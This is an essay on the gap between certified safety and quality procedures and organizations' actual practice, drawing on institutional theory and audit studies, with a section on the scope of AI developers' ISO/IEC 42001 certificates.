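# The gap between certified safety procedures and what organizations actually do

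## What certification checks and what it leaves unchecked

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between an organization's formal structure (its official rules, roles, procedures and documents) and its daily work. Suppose a chemical plant has an emergency pump that would move a spill into a holding tank. The plant's manual requires a technician to run the pump for ten minutes every Monday, note the pressure and sign a form. The technician is short of time on Mondays and the pump has always started, so she copies last week's pressure onto a new form and signs it. Her supervisor countersigns the month's forms all at once. The plant has a complete set of signed test forms even though nobody has run the pump since spring.

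Customers, regulators and neighbours cannot watch the Monday test. At best they see the manual, but more often they see only a certificate from an outside auditor who has examined how the plant manages safety. The certificate gives the plant legitimacy, which is outsiders' belief that an organization is run properly and deserves support. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt many of their procedures to gain legitimacy. How justified the outsiders' belief is depends a good deal on what the auditor examined.

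### What ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the best-known certifiable standards, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment. Both are management system standards, which prescribe how an organization manages quality or environmental matters but not what results it must achieve.

To conform to ISO 9001, a firm has to set a quality policy and objectives, identify and control the processes that affect its product, keep records, ensure its staff are competent, and correct what goes wrong. Senior managers have to review the system periodically. The final draft of the newest edition, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), contains only generic requirements, meant for organizations of any type or size, whatever their product. Because the same requirements have to fit both a bakery and a jet engine maker, they cannot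 include a maximum defect rate.

ISO 14001 follows the same plan. The firm lists how its work affects the environment, finds out which laws apply, commits itself to preventing pollution, and sets its own targets for improvement. Ferrón Vílchez (2017), in *The dark side of ISO 14001*, points out that the standard addresses process, not results. She cites research by Yin and Schmeidler in which certified facilities differed significantly in environmental performance, even within one industry and at a similar size. So two paint factories can hold the same certificate and release very different amounts of solvent, even if neither auditor made a mistake.

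ISO revised both standards in 2026. The new ISO 14001 came out in April, and certified organizations have until April 2029 to adopt it, according to *ISO 9001 and 14001 2026 Updates* (2026), a notice from the British trade association BPMA. The certification company LRQA gave 16 September 2026 as the publication date for ISO 9001 in its *ISO 9001 revision update*, and the training firm Behaviour confirms in *Training in 2027* that the new edition came out that day. It also has a three-year transition, so most valid certificates presumably still refer to the 2015 editions. The core requirements stay the same, but one addition bears on decoupling. The new ISO 9001 puts more weight on leaders' duty to promote a quality culture and ethical behaviour, as the certification company DNV explains in *Revision of ISO 9001 progressing to final stage*. Auditors will still need visible evidence of that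 culture, and organizations can show a poster or a training record more easily than a habit.

Certificate totals are hard to compare from one year to the next. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certification company's summary, gives the latest figures. For 2024 it lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, covering 2,321,640 sites, and 676,232 for ISO 14001, covering 1,176,389 sites. For 2023 it lists 837,978 and 300,410 certificates, which would mean growth of 76% and 125% in a year. That increase is almost certainly an effect of reporting. ISO's *Strong growth in energy and food management system standards* (2015) had already warned that totals fluctuate because certification bodies report varying numbers and some take part in one year but not the next. China seems to account for nearly all of the jump, with 651,851 of the ISO 9001 certificates for 2024 and 381,019 of those for ISO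 14001. Without them, the 2024 totals (822,267 and 295,213) are within 2% of the world totals for 2023. A longer comparison is safer. ISO (2017) counted 1,106,356 and 346,189 certificates for 2016, so over eight years ISO 9001 grew by about a third and ISO 14001 nearly doubled.

### From the standard to the certificate

ISO writes the standards and leaves the rest to others. ISO performs no certification itself and issues no certificates.

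The firm does the first part of the certification work itself. It builds a management system, consisting of the policies, responsibilities, procedures and records it intends to use to meet the standard. Then it carries out internal audits, in which its own employees or a hired consultant compare what is done with the standard and the firm's procedures and report to management. At the chemical plant, the internal auditor would be the first person with a formal duty to notice the copied pressure readings, and may well be a colleague of the technician who copied them.

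Next the firm hires a certification body, usually a private company, for a certification audit, which is an outside check that a management system conforms to a standard. Certification bodies must themselves follow a standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The Indian accreditation body NABCB lists requirements of this kind in a form for its assessors, the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). One is a legally enforceable agreement between the certification body and each client that covers all the client's sites within the scope of the certificate. The certification body must also keep authority over its own certification decisions. A first audit has two stages. The auditor reads the documents and judges whether the firm is ready, and later comes back to see whether people use the system the documents describe.

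The audited firm pays for its own certification, so an auditor who refuses a certificate puts the certification body's income at risk. At SQS, a Swiss certification body, three standards (ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and the occupational safety standard ISO 45001) bring in most of the turnover and made up 66% of all certifications in 2025. Certification bodies have some protections against this conflict of interest. Schellman, an American certification body, has an independent committee to safeguard its impartiality, a public directory in which anyone can look up a client's status, and a policy for suspending certificates.

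An accreditation body assesses whether a certification body is competent and impartial. Britain has UKAS, the United States has the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), and India has NABCB. The accreditation body also decides which standards the certification body may issue accredited certificates for. One UKAS schedule, for example, includes ISO 9001, the 2015 and 2026 editions of ISO 14001, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Audited firms pay the certification body, which pays the accreditation body, so the firms' fees ultimately finance both. Accreditors review the certification body's files and accompany some of its auditors on visits, but they do not audit the certified firms again themselves.

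A certificate normally lasts three years. During that time the auditor returns for surveillance audits, which are shorter than the first audit and cover only part of the system. A recertification audit then covers the whole system, and the cycle starts again. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, a page on the software company's AI certificates, describes annual visits and a renewal every three years. A security certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2024), a certification body, issued to Google follows the same pattern. Its expiry date is in May 2024, three years after the previous cycle ended, and the certifier commits to performing surveillance audits until then under a separately dated agreement.

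### What an auditor sees

An auditor has only a few days on site, so she judges the system from a sample of departments, employee interviews, jobs she observes and records. She records a nonconformity when the firm fails to meet a requirement, whether it comes from the standard or from the firm's own procedures. ISO 14001 does not require Monday pump tests, but the plant's manual does, so a missed test counts against the plant. Vaguer procedures are harder to break, which is one reason to read a clean audit report with some care. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the system can do its job, and the firm must correct it before it can receive the certificate. For a minor one, a plan for correction is usually enough, and the auditor checks at the next visit whether the firm carried it out.

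Sampling limits what the auditor can find, even when the evidence is plain. Suppose one pump form in twenty is false and she would recognise a false form at sight. If she draws ten forms at random, there is still about a 60% chance that none of them is false. In practice she would not recognise a false form at sight, because a copied reading looks like a real one and the form has its number, signature and countersignature. To find the problem, she would have to wonder why the pressure never varies, compare the forms with the pump's running-hours meter, or ask the technician to start the pump while she watches. A good auditor may do any of these, but one who only compares documents with each other will find that they agree.

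Certification bodies disclose the limits of their assessments, at least in the small print. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2021), a quality certificate for Google, refers to the inherent limitations of assessment by sample and adds that the certifier does not vouch for how well the company performs. Many customers would take the word "certified" to mean more than this.

A company can also limit a certificate's scope to one division or one kind of work. The ISO 9001 certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2026) issued for Google Cloud covers the development, deployment and customer support of enterprise software in two product areas, Google Cloud Platform and Google Workspace. Someone told only that "Google has ISO 9001" could wrongly assume that the audit covered the search engine.

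### Three ways for paper and practice to part

The copied pump forms are a case of policy-practice decoupling, in which an organization does not follow its own written rule. Sometimes managers intend this from the start. They want the certificate because a customer demands it, so they buy or write a manual but never give anyone time to follow it. Researchers call this symbolic adoption, which means taking on a standard for appearance, with little change to the work. Its opposite is substantive adoption. Ferrón Vílchez describes symbolic adopters of ISO 14001 as firms that seek the support of institutions without necessarily committing to improvement. She cites a study by Olivier Boiral, who found a "ritual integration" of the standard in firms where employees were little involved and outside pressure was strong.

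Now suppose the technician runs the pump every Monday as the manual prescribes, but the manual says to keep the outlet valve closed. The test can never reveal a blocked pipe. This is means-ends decoupling, in which people follow a written rule but the rule does not achieve its purpose. An audit is poorly suited to finding it because everyone at the plant is following the procedure. ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 do require a firm to evaluate whether its measures work, which gives an alert auditor grounds to question the procedure, but the firm largely decides how to do that evaluation.

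The test may also have lapsed without anyone deciding to skip it. The technician ran the pump every Monday for two years, missed one during a rush, saw that nothing went wrong, and missed another. Her replacement learned the job from her and not from the manual. This is practical drift, the slow, unplanned movement of daily work away from written procedure. Like symbolic adoption, it results in a rule that nobody follows, and an auditor may see identical forms in both cases. The remedy depends on the cause. Managers who only wanted the certificate need a reason to want the test. If the plant has drifted, its managers may not know that the test is being skipped, and telling them could solve most of the problem.

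### AI developers' documents and their ISO certificates

Companies that develop advanced AI have their own formal safety structures, most of which have little to do with ISO. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. One example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A system card is the report on testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes its own framework and usually its own system cards, and can revise them.

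A developer can have an outside body certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023. The standard applies the approach of ISO 9001 to AI, covering policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessment, monitoring and continual improvement, and it shares ISO 9001's main limitation. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* explains to customers that the standard mandates no specific AI controls but offers a framework and a checklist of them. A company records which controls it applies in a statement of applicability. For example, the software company ServiceNow's certificate covers the management system behind ServiceNow AI, in the company's roles as producer and provider of AI, in accordance with one numbered version of that statement. ISO/IEC 42001 does not set the level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, which is the kind of question a safety framework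 exists to answer.

Several leading developers hold the certificate. Google Cloud announced its certification in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024) and lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as covered. Microsoft has certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, and reports regular third-party audits against the standard for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. These are all products that customers use. Neither company lists research on unreleased models or the use of such models inside the company.

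The scope of Anthropic's certificate is less clear. Anthropic (2025) announced in January that Schellman, which is accredited by ANAB, had certified its AI management system. It called the certificate "independent validation" that it had implemented a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and presented it as building on earlier work that included the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic names no products in the announcement but mentions policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, so the scope may reach further than a product list would. On the other hand, it includes ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms an entry for the standard but has no scope statement. On either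 reading, Schellman certified the management system. It did not certify that Anthropic keeps to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic did not claim that Schellman had.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, does not list an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (28 July 2026) is a table with columns for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), ISO/IEC 27701 (privacy) and SOC 2, a US audit report on a company's controls. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* adds two standards for security and privacy in cloud services. A company can hold a certificate without advertising it, so OpenAI may have one that these pages omit.

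## Why organizations adopt procedures they do not follow

A firm may benefit from writing a manual and paying an auditor to check it, even if it then works some other way. Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* that outsiders reward the firm for having the procedure, and most of them will never find out whether anyone uses it.

The older view, going back to the sociologist Max Weber, was that bureaucracies spread because formal rules are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. That can only be true if people follow the rules, but field researchers had often found employees breaking them, managers leaving decisions unimplemented, and inspections so vague that they coordinated very little. Formal structure kept growing anyway, and Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain that growth without assuming that anyone was using the structure.

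### Why having the rule pays

Meyer and Rowan (1977) called the rules that organizations take over from society "myths". A myth in this sense prescribes a technical-looking way to achieve some social purpose. It may be effective, but people accept it as proper without first evaluating whether it works. Personality tests for job applicants, for example, may well pick out good employees, but an employer who uses them looks competent before there are any results to examine.

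Myths come from laws, the courts' definitions of negligence, professional training and public opinion. Organizations also help make them. Car producers, for instance, try to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car, which their competitors must then meet too.

Safety rules are among the paper's examples. Once safety and pollution had become public issues, organizations needed formal safety rules, departments and programs. A building's owner needs No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforces them, to avoid a charge of negligence and, in the extreme case, to stop the state from closing the building. Similarly, economic forecasts may go unread or disbelieved, but they reassure investors and let managers show that they acted prudently if the plan fails. A safety manual could also help managers show that they had acted prudently after an accident.

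The legitimacy that organizations gain by adopting procedures brings in resources. Banks lend more readily, donors give, and public funding continues from year to year almost automatically. In extreme cases, a government may pay a large defence contractor for following the agreed procedures even if the product is ineffective.

Organizations vary in how much they depend on this kind of support. Meyer and Rowan describe a continuum from producers whose output buyers can easily judge to organizations such as schools. A customer can inspect a car and a court can condemn it, but it is much harder to show that a high school graduate is defective. Safety probably belongs near the schools' end, because a chemical plant that has gone a year without a spill looks the same to its neighbours whether or not its emergency pump works.

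### Conflicts between the rules and the work

Such rules cause trouble when the organization also has to get work done. Some rules cost money. A bus company, for example, must serve its required routes even when there are no passengers. Other rules are too general for the case at hand, as when the conventional treatment makes little sense for a particular patient. ISO's generic requirements are prone to this problem, although firms can reduce it by writing sensible procedures.

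The rules also conflict with each other because they come from different parts of society. For example, many parties, from governments to individual teachers, may claim to decide what a school teaches.

Meyer and Rowan consider four alternatives to decoupling for an organization facing these conflicts. It could refuse the rules and present itself as simply efficient, but it may be unable to prove its efficiency, and it would lose the support that conformity brings. It could follow every rule rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders whose demands get in the way, but staff and customers would soon lose patience if it could not handle ordinary business with the outside world. It could admit openly that its rules do not fit its work, which would destroy the legitimacy it adopted them to gain. Or it could promise reform, but that would concede that its present structure is not proper.

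For the manager of the chemical plant, leaving the manual on the shelf and asking no questions is easier than the main alternatives. He could tell customers that the plant operates without a pump procedure, stop other work every Monday until the technician has finished, or announce either that nobody has run the pump since spring or that somebody will from next year.

### How the gap stays open

An organization that checked closely whether its work matched its rules would mostly produce a public record of the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan therefore expect organizations of this type to keep their formal structure separate from their actual work, and they list several ways organizations do this.

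Managers delegate the work to professionals and do not monitor it. Goals become vague, or people measure activity instead of results. In the paper's phrasing, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and schools produce students rather than learning. Performance data disappear from view. Because the formal rules conflict with one another, employees settle practical problems informally, and getting along with colleagues becomes very valuable.

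Organizations can keep procedures they do not follow because of a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly. A plant supervisor who countersigns a month of pump forms at one sitting is relying on that assumption. To check the forms, she would have to compare the readings or ask for a demonstration, and either would show the technician that the supervisor doubted her word. On this account, inspection lowers morale because it publicly implies that good faith is not enough, so organizations try to keep it to a minimum or turn it into a ceremony.

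Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government offices cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable than inspecting everything.

Certification audits seem to contradict the theory, since firms invite the inspectors in and pay for the visits. The theory can still account for an audit that is largely ceremonial, such as one in which the auditor compares documents only with other documents. But audits vary a good deal in how ceremonial they are, and the 1977 paper gives no way to predict which ones will be.

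### Why firms in one field hold the same documents

Organizations in the same industry tend to resemble each other on paper but differ in what they do. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) attributed the resemblance to three kinds of pressure. They argued that the main force behind bureaucracy had moved from market competition to the state and the professions.

Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organization, such as governments and large customers. For example, a car maker may tell its suppliers to get ISO 9001 certificates or lose their contracts. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. A small supplier that doesn't know how to demonstrate quality will copy the manual of a firm that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Quality managers take similar courses, read the same guidance and carry their habits from one employer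 to the next.

DiMaggio and Powell turned these ideas into hypotheses about conditions including dependence on a concentrated source of resources, ambiguous goals, uncertain technology and the degree of professionalization. They also pointed out that managers who act rationally to change their organizations paradoxically make them more alike. Zucker (1987) noted in her review, *Institutional Theories of Organization*, that the pressure sometimes comes from within the organization.

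None of this yet explains why people would neglect the documents, since a supplier that adopts ISO 9001 under pressure from a car maker might still follow it exactly. According to the review *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, organizations decouple when what outsiders expect conflicts with the work, or when outsiders expect incompatible things. Copying another firm's manual makes the first kind of conflict more likely, because the manual describes that firm's machines. According to the same review, decoupling is a core idea of institutional theory but had received limited scholarly attention.

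### Plans that companies announced and did not carry out

Decoupling has been neglected partly because it is hard to measure. A researcher can count the organizations that have a policy but would need to study each one from the inside to see what people do with it. Most of the early evidence therefore came from case studies. James Westphal and Edward Zajac avoided this problem by studying policies that leave a public record both when a company adopts them and when it carries them out.

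Long-term incentive plans are supposed to tie top managers' pay to the company's results over several years. The board reserves shares for the plan but may never grant them to the executives. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, Westphal and Zajac (1994) followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted plans and then used them little or not at all. They later reported that companies granted no shares under 54% of plans.

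Unused plans were especially common at companies with powerful chief executives and at those that had been performing badly. Early adopters were more likely to want the plan for its stated purpose, while later ones may have wanted the legitimacy it brought. If the same holds for management standards, a certificate is less informative once everyone in the industry is expected to have one.

*Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) used data from more than 400 corporations over ten years and concluded that purely symbolic plans could produce significant positive reactions among stockholders. The plans also deterred other reforms that would have reduced chief executives' control over their boards, which suggests that an unused policy may do harm.

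Their most detailed study is about share buybacks. In a buyback, the board authorizes the company to purchase a stated number of its own shares. Investors tend to welcome the announcement because it suggests that managers are confident, and because managers cannot use money returned to shareholders to expand the company for their own benefit. The authorization does not set dates for the purchases.

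*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examined share buyback programs at 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991. The companies adopted 544 programs between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. The study followed each program for five years and calculated the fraction of the available shares that the company bought, which averaged 9% a year. Its figures for the companies' earlier programs imply that those ended with about 43% of the shares bought, on average, so the typical program was partly carried out but far from completed.

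Companies whose chief executives had more power over the board carried out less of their programs. An index of this power combined how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, what portion of them had joined after him, whether he also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors held. The effect is small. A one-point rise on the index, about one standard deviation, goes with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in yearly purchases, which averaged 9%.

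Connections between boards mattered more. When a company shares directors with other companies that have buyback programs, the model predicts that its yearly purchases will be about two points lower if those companies bought none of the shares in their programs than if they bought all of them. Ties to companies with unused incentive plans had nearly as large an effect, and a company's own history of unused incentive plans also mattered. Westphal and Zajac interpret this as executives learning, from colleagues or from experience, that they can announce a policy and not carry it out without being penalized. The pattern is stronger where executives have the power to act on that knowledge.

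Another possible explanation is that circumstances changed, for example because a lawsuit, a price war or an unexpected research project used up the cash. The paper argues that such events are more or less random and should not correlate with who sits on which board. The results for the control variables are also hard to reconcile with a simple shortage of money, since companies with more cash flow per share bought slightly less of their own stock and companies with more debt bought slightly more.

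I think a more serious problem is that a buyback program permits purchases but does not require them. A company that buys nothing has broken no rule, unlike a technician who copies last week's pressure reading. The buyback results are good evidence that companies announce policies partly for their effect on an audience, but weaker evidence about how often employees disobey written procedures. Neither buybacks nor executive pay has much to do with safety.

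### When people follow the rule and nothing improves

Investors in the 1980s had little reason to check whether a company completed its buyback. Many organizations now face much closer scrutiny. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this scrutiny partly moves the gap elsewhere rather than closing it.

Bromley and Powell distinguish policy-practice decoupling, as with the copied pump forms, from means-ends decoupling, as with the pump test that can never reveal a blocked pipe. Growing demands for accountability and transparency push organizations to follow their policies on more and more matters, from protecting nature to employee morale. In many of these areas, it is unclear which activities lead to which results, so an organization can prove that it performed an activity without knowing whether it helped. Bromley and Powell consider means-ends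 decoupling the more common and more consequential form today.

They expect internal structures to become more complicated, organizations to remain in perpetual reform, and resources to drift away from core goals. At the chemical plant, for example, a customer might demand proof of the Monday pump tests, so the plant would buy an electronic logging system and appoint someone to run it. The technician would then test the pump every week without fail, but with the outlet valve closed, because the manual prescribes it. After a disappointing emergency drill, management might add a second log, even though a flow meter would have cost less and revealed the blocked pipe.

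The mechanism is plausible because monitors count what they can see, and it is easier to see that a test was completed than that a pump would work in an emergency. But the claim that means-ends decoupling has become more common comes from a review and critique of existing research, and nobody has counted both kinds of gap over time. Such a count would be hard to make because means-ends decoupling is invisible in fields where results are difficult to measure.

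Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to using "decoupling" both for failing to follow a policy and for following one that does not work. They were replying to Wijen, who had applied the distinction to sustainability standards and argued for a trade-off in which strictly enforcing compliance may limit how far adopters achieve a standard's goals. Haack and Schoeneborn see the failure to follow a policy as a problem of legitimacy, which outsiders can remedy by monitoring and punishing, and a rule that does not work as a technical problem, which calls for better design. They also argue that, in the tradition Meyer and Rowan drew on, an organization's ends are not fixed, because people often discover what they want by seeing what they are able to do. There are therefore no stable ends from which means could be decoupled.

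The point about remedies seems right to me, and it matters in practice. More frequent inspections might catch a forged form but would do nothing about the valve. The objection to the shared label is less convincing. The 1977 paper already uses a hospital that treats without curing as an example of how decoupled organizations replace results with activities. Someone who relies on a certificate is also equally exposed in both cases.

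### Whether the theory needs bad faith, and whether it could be wrong

An organization can adopt procedures it does not follow without anyone lying. It is enough that a manager trusts a professional, a supervisor is too polite to check and a customer takes the certificate at face value. Much of the vocabulary of this literature ("myth", "ceremony", "symbolic") suggests deception, but Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence and good faith they describe are "in no way fraudulent". People who commit themselves to an organization's public face also commit themselves to making things work behind it.

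In their buyback study, Westphal and Zajac argue that decoupling may serve powerful executives as well as the organization, because it lets those executives keep control of the cash. But the study observed only whether companies bought the shares, and some executives may have fully meant to buy them. Practice can also depart from procedure through practical drift, without anyone trying to impress others, so an unused procedure is not by itself evidence of any of these motives.

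Another worry is that the theory could explain anything. If a firm follows an outside rule, researchers can say it yielded to institutional pressure, and if it ignores the rule, they can say it decoupled. The critical essay *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* reports that one of its authors, an institutional theorist, feared the approach was trying to become all things to all people.

This is a fair complaint about loose usage. Any procedure that people ignore can be labelled "decoupled" after the fact, and the label then adds nothing. But the theory yields predictions when researchers specify them. Meyer and Rowan suggested several tests, including an experiment on whether banks would lend more to firms whose plans came with econometric projections. Westphal and Zajac predicted in advance which companies would not complete their buybacks, and not all the results matched. Indirect ties to companies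 with unused incentive plans, through the board of a shared financial institution, had no significant effect. A company's own record of incomplete buybacks was a weak predictor unless the chief executive was powerful.

The 1977 argument treats delegation to professionals as one way organizations maintain the gap. In *Decoupling Under Scrutiny*, Brandtner (2021) compared nonprofits' survey answers in a large US metropolitan area with about five million words from their websites. He found that professionalism and evaluation help prevent inconsistencies between the two. This is evidence against the 1977 argument, at least for nonprofits, but it is not strong evidence, because survey answers are also statements and he did not observe the work.

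In 1996, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker asked how a structure can keep its symbolic power once it is widely known to have almost no effect on what people do, a puzzle that Haack and Schoeneborn recall. One would expect that power to fade. Westphal and Zajac report that they found no sign of this in the stock market, where investors did not discount buyback announcements as evidence of unfinished programs accumulated. They explain that a sceptical investor's response depends on whether she thinks the rest of the market is sceptical too, and past announcements had reliably raised prices. However, they also note that financial economists of the period hardly discussed the possibility of decoupling. The decoupling may therefore not have been widely known, in which case the puzzle remains unsolved.

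### When ignoring the rule protects the work

Some of the gap is arguably useful, because outside rules are general and may not suit the particular work. Suppose the plant's manual calls for running the pump for ten minutes, but it was written for an older pump and the new one would overheat in that time. The technician runs it for three minutes and writes "ten", which leaves the pump in better condition than if she had followed the manual. Meyer and Rowan argue more generally that decoupling lets an organization keep the formal structure that outsiders demand while its activities vary with practical needs.

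They do not claim that decoupling makes organizations work better overall. They write that decoupled structures shield activity from demands for efficiency and to that extent produce ineffectiveness, but may also work better in the long run because they bind people to act in good faith. They give no evidence on which effect is larger.

I disagree with one part of this argument when it is applied to safety procedures. The technician's judgment may be excellent, but her form is false. An engineer who uses the forms to decide when to replace the bearings will work from the wrong running time, and nobody reading them can tell her from a colleague who never starts the pump. The example supports changing the rule rather than quietly breaking it. The plant can do that fairly easily because it wrote the rule itself, as firms do for most of their procedures under ISO 14001. The case for quiet deviation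 is stronger where a law or a customer's contract sets the rule and the people doing the work cannot change it.

Haack and Schoeneborn defend the gap differently, as a stage that organizations pass through. When critics accuse a company of neglecting its environmental policy and its managers publicly promise to do better, the managers become "morally entrapped" because anyone can hold them to the promise. Over time, practice may move toward the policy. If so, pressing companies never to promise more than they already do would remove one route to improvement.

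The American evidence is less hopeful. Companies that had left an incentive plan unused were less likely to carry out a later buyback, and the unused plans helped them fend off other reforms. Both accounts can be true if the outcome depends on whether anyone is watching. Entrapment requires a critic who notices the unkept promise and keeps bringing it up, and stockholders who had already rewarded the announcement did not do this.

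## How staff prepare for and pass certification audits

Part of a certification auditor's job is to notice when an organization doesn't follow its own procedures, but audits are scheduled in advance. A chemical plant, for example, knows the date weeks ahead and can guess most of the documents the auditor will ask for. What staff do in those weeks is hard to study, because a firm that tidies up for an auditor will probably do the same for a researcher. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with people who have been through an audit.

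### Enthusiasts, dissidents and people who go along

Olivier Boiral, a management researcher at Université Laval in Quebec, conducted almost 50 interviews outside the workplace for *ISO 9000* (2003), a study of the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001. Certificates are worth money to companies, which encourages uncritical statements, and Boiral wanted to avoid these. Earlier researchers had mostly debated whether the standards improved quality and performance, and had written much less about how the managers and employees who had to implement them saw them or resisted them.

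Many respondents criticized the system, and those who supported it often did so only superficially. Boiral sorted the respondents into quality enthusiasts, ceremonial integrators and dissidents.

The quality enthusiasts believed in the standard and spoke of it as a success, much like the managers whose "rhetoric of success" Mark Zbaracki described in a 1998 study of total quality programs. The ceremonial integrators outwardly supported the system, as certification required, but had little conviction that it helped them. The dissidents opposed it. Neither of these two groups shared the enthusiasts' rhetoric.

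All three attitudes could exist toward the same Monday pump test. The quality manager who designed it may be proud of it, while the supervisor countersigns the forms because the certificate requires them and the technician thinks the test is a waste of time. Each would give a visitor a different answer about whether the plant has really adopted ISO 14001. DiMaggio and Powell's account of outside pressure explains why the plant has the same manual as its competitors, but Boiral shows that people inside then reinterpret, renegotiate and modify what they were pressured to adopt. Calling a whole firm a symbolic adopter can therefore be misleading, since one department may follow the manual while another ignores it.

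Boiral also interprets certification as a rite of passage, a ceremony that moves someone from one status to another. People's strategies for getting through it depended on their group. An enthusiast might use the coming audit to get a new flow meter approved, while a ceremonial integrator would mainly want the audit to be over. In *ISO 9000*, Boiral and Roy (2007) later extended the typology to four groups and statistically related each to the problems and benefits that organizations experienced.

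### From one visit to the next

Boiral returned to certification in *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012), this time with 60 respondents. Together, the interview studies suggest a cycle that follows the audit schedule. The chemical plant is one example.

The certification cycle starts with the documents. If a consultant or the quality manager writes the manual at a desk, a technician may not see the procedure for testing a pump until it is finished. Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) covers nine certified organizations in Canada, where employees had only a vague grasp of the environmental management system they were part of. The standard requires people to know the firm's environmental policy and how their own jobs affect the environment, so this vagueness was probably a shortfall in itself, even though the organizations were certified. It doesn't prove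 that employees neglected their work, because a technician can test a pump well without knowing that the test is related to ISO 14001.

Managers in those organizations were under outside pressure to get certified, while people inside doubted that the system was much use. Adopting it ceremonially satisfied the outsiders without requiring anyone inside to settle whether it was useful.

As an audit approaches, staff fill in records they should have kept throughout the year. Some of this is fairly harmless. If a technician tested a pump in March but forgot the form, completing it in September makes the record less reliable, but the test did happen. The preparation can also be useful because staff catch up on overdue jobs, such as calibrating a pressure gauge. But staff can invent a reading as quickly as they can remember one, and the records look the same either way.

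Staff who know the audit date can also let a weekly routine lapse until the audit approaches. Suppose the technician tests the pump properly each week for the six weeks before the annual audit and skips the test for the rest of the year. She has done 6 of 52 tests, or about 12%, but if the auditor asks her to start the pump, she will do it well because she has been practising. Watching the work is a better check than reading forms, but it is much less useful when staff know the date in advance.

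Managers also coach the employees whom the auditor may interview. It is hard to say where coaching becomes deception. Showing a technician where the manual is and explaining why the pump matters is ordinary training, and an audit that prompts it has done some good. Telling her to say she did a task every Monday when she missed some weeks is a lie. A good deal of coaching probably falls in between, such as advice to answer only the question the auditor asked. Witnesses in court are given the same advice, and in an audit it likewise keeps the questioner from learning about anything she didn't already suspect.

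The auditor then takes a sample and writes up what she finds. In a survey of certified companies that the trade magazine Quality Digest published when the 2000 edition of ISO 9001 was new, about 13% reported no nonconformities, a figure the magazine found surprising. Firms certified to QS-9000, the car industry's version of the standard, differed little from the others. This counts against one suggested explanation, that car makers' suppliers worked especially hard to perfect their systems because they could lose their biggest customers. A result with no nonconformities could come from an excellent system, thorough preparation, vague procedures or a lenient auditor, and the survey results don't distinguish between these causes.

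A plant has to respond to any audit findings, but it may do so mostly on paper. Suppose an auditor notices three unsigned pump forms. The plant sends all supervisors a reminder, holds a twenty-minute briefing, collects signatures on an attendance sheet, and files these records as its corrective action. At the next visit, the auditor sees that the plant did what it promised and that every form is signed, so she closes the finding, although nobody has yet started the pump.

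There is little evidence about what happens to findings after the visit. *Why safety audits fail*, a trade press article in HSM, describes expensively bound reports gathering dust in cupboards, with the columns for who should act, and by when, left blank. It also says that audits find the same problems year after year. This is one writer's impression of workplace safety audits in general. A certificate depends on some response to each finding, so organizations seeking one presumably leave fewer columns blank and are more likely to produce an attendance sheet.

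After the audit visit, attention lapses. The quality manager goes back to customer complaints, the supervisor stops asking for forms, and the next surveillance audit is about a year away. The certificate remains valid throughout, so a customer who looks it up can't learn from it how the plant currently operates.

### Degrees without learning

Boiral (2012) compares such certificates to degrees that students obtain without learning. A student can ignore a course until the last week, memorize the likely answers, pass the exam, and forget the answers within a month. Her employer sees the diploma and assumes she knows the subject.

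Much of this applies to both exams and certification audits. An exam has a date and a syllabus and tests only a sample of the material, so candidates concentrate on what is likely to come up and study hardest in the weeks just before. They may want the qualification more than the learning, and the people who rely on the qualification were not present at the exam.

In some respects, though, comparing audit preparation to cramming for an exam is too generous to certification. A student who crams knows the material on the day of the exam, but the plant that backdates its forms never tested the pump, so the forms are false even on the day of the audit. And unlike students, who don't write their own exam questions, a firm writes most of the procedures it is audited against and can leave out whatever it expects to fail.

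In other respects, the comparison with exams is unfair to certification. A chemist keeps her degree for life without resitting the exam, while a firm has to show an auditor every year that its system is still running. A graduate's knowledge may fade, but a firm's can also leave with its staff, even if the firm never cheated. If the technician who understood the pump retires without a proper handover to her successor, the plant loses that knowledge, however thoroughly it had learned it.

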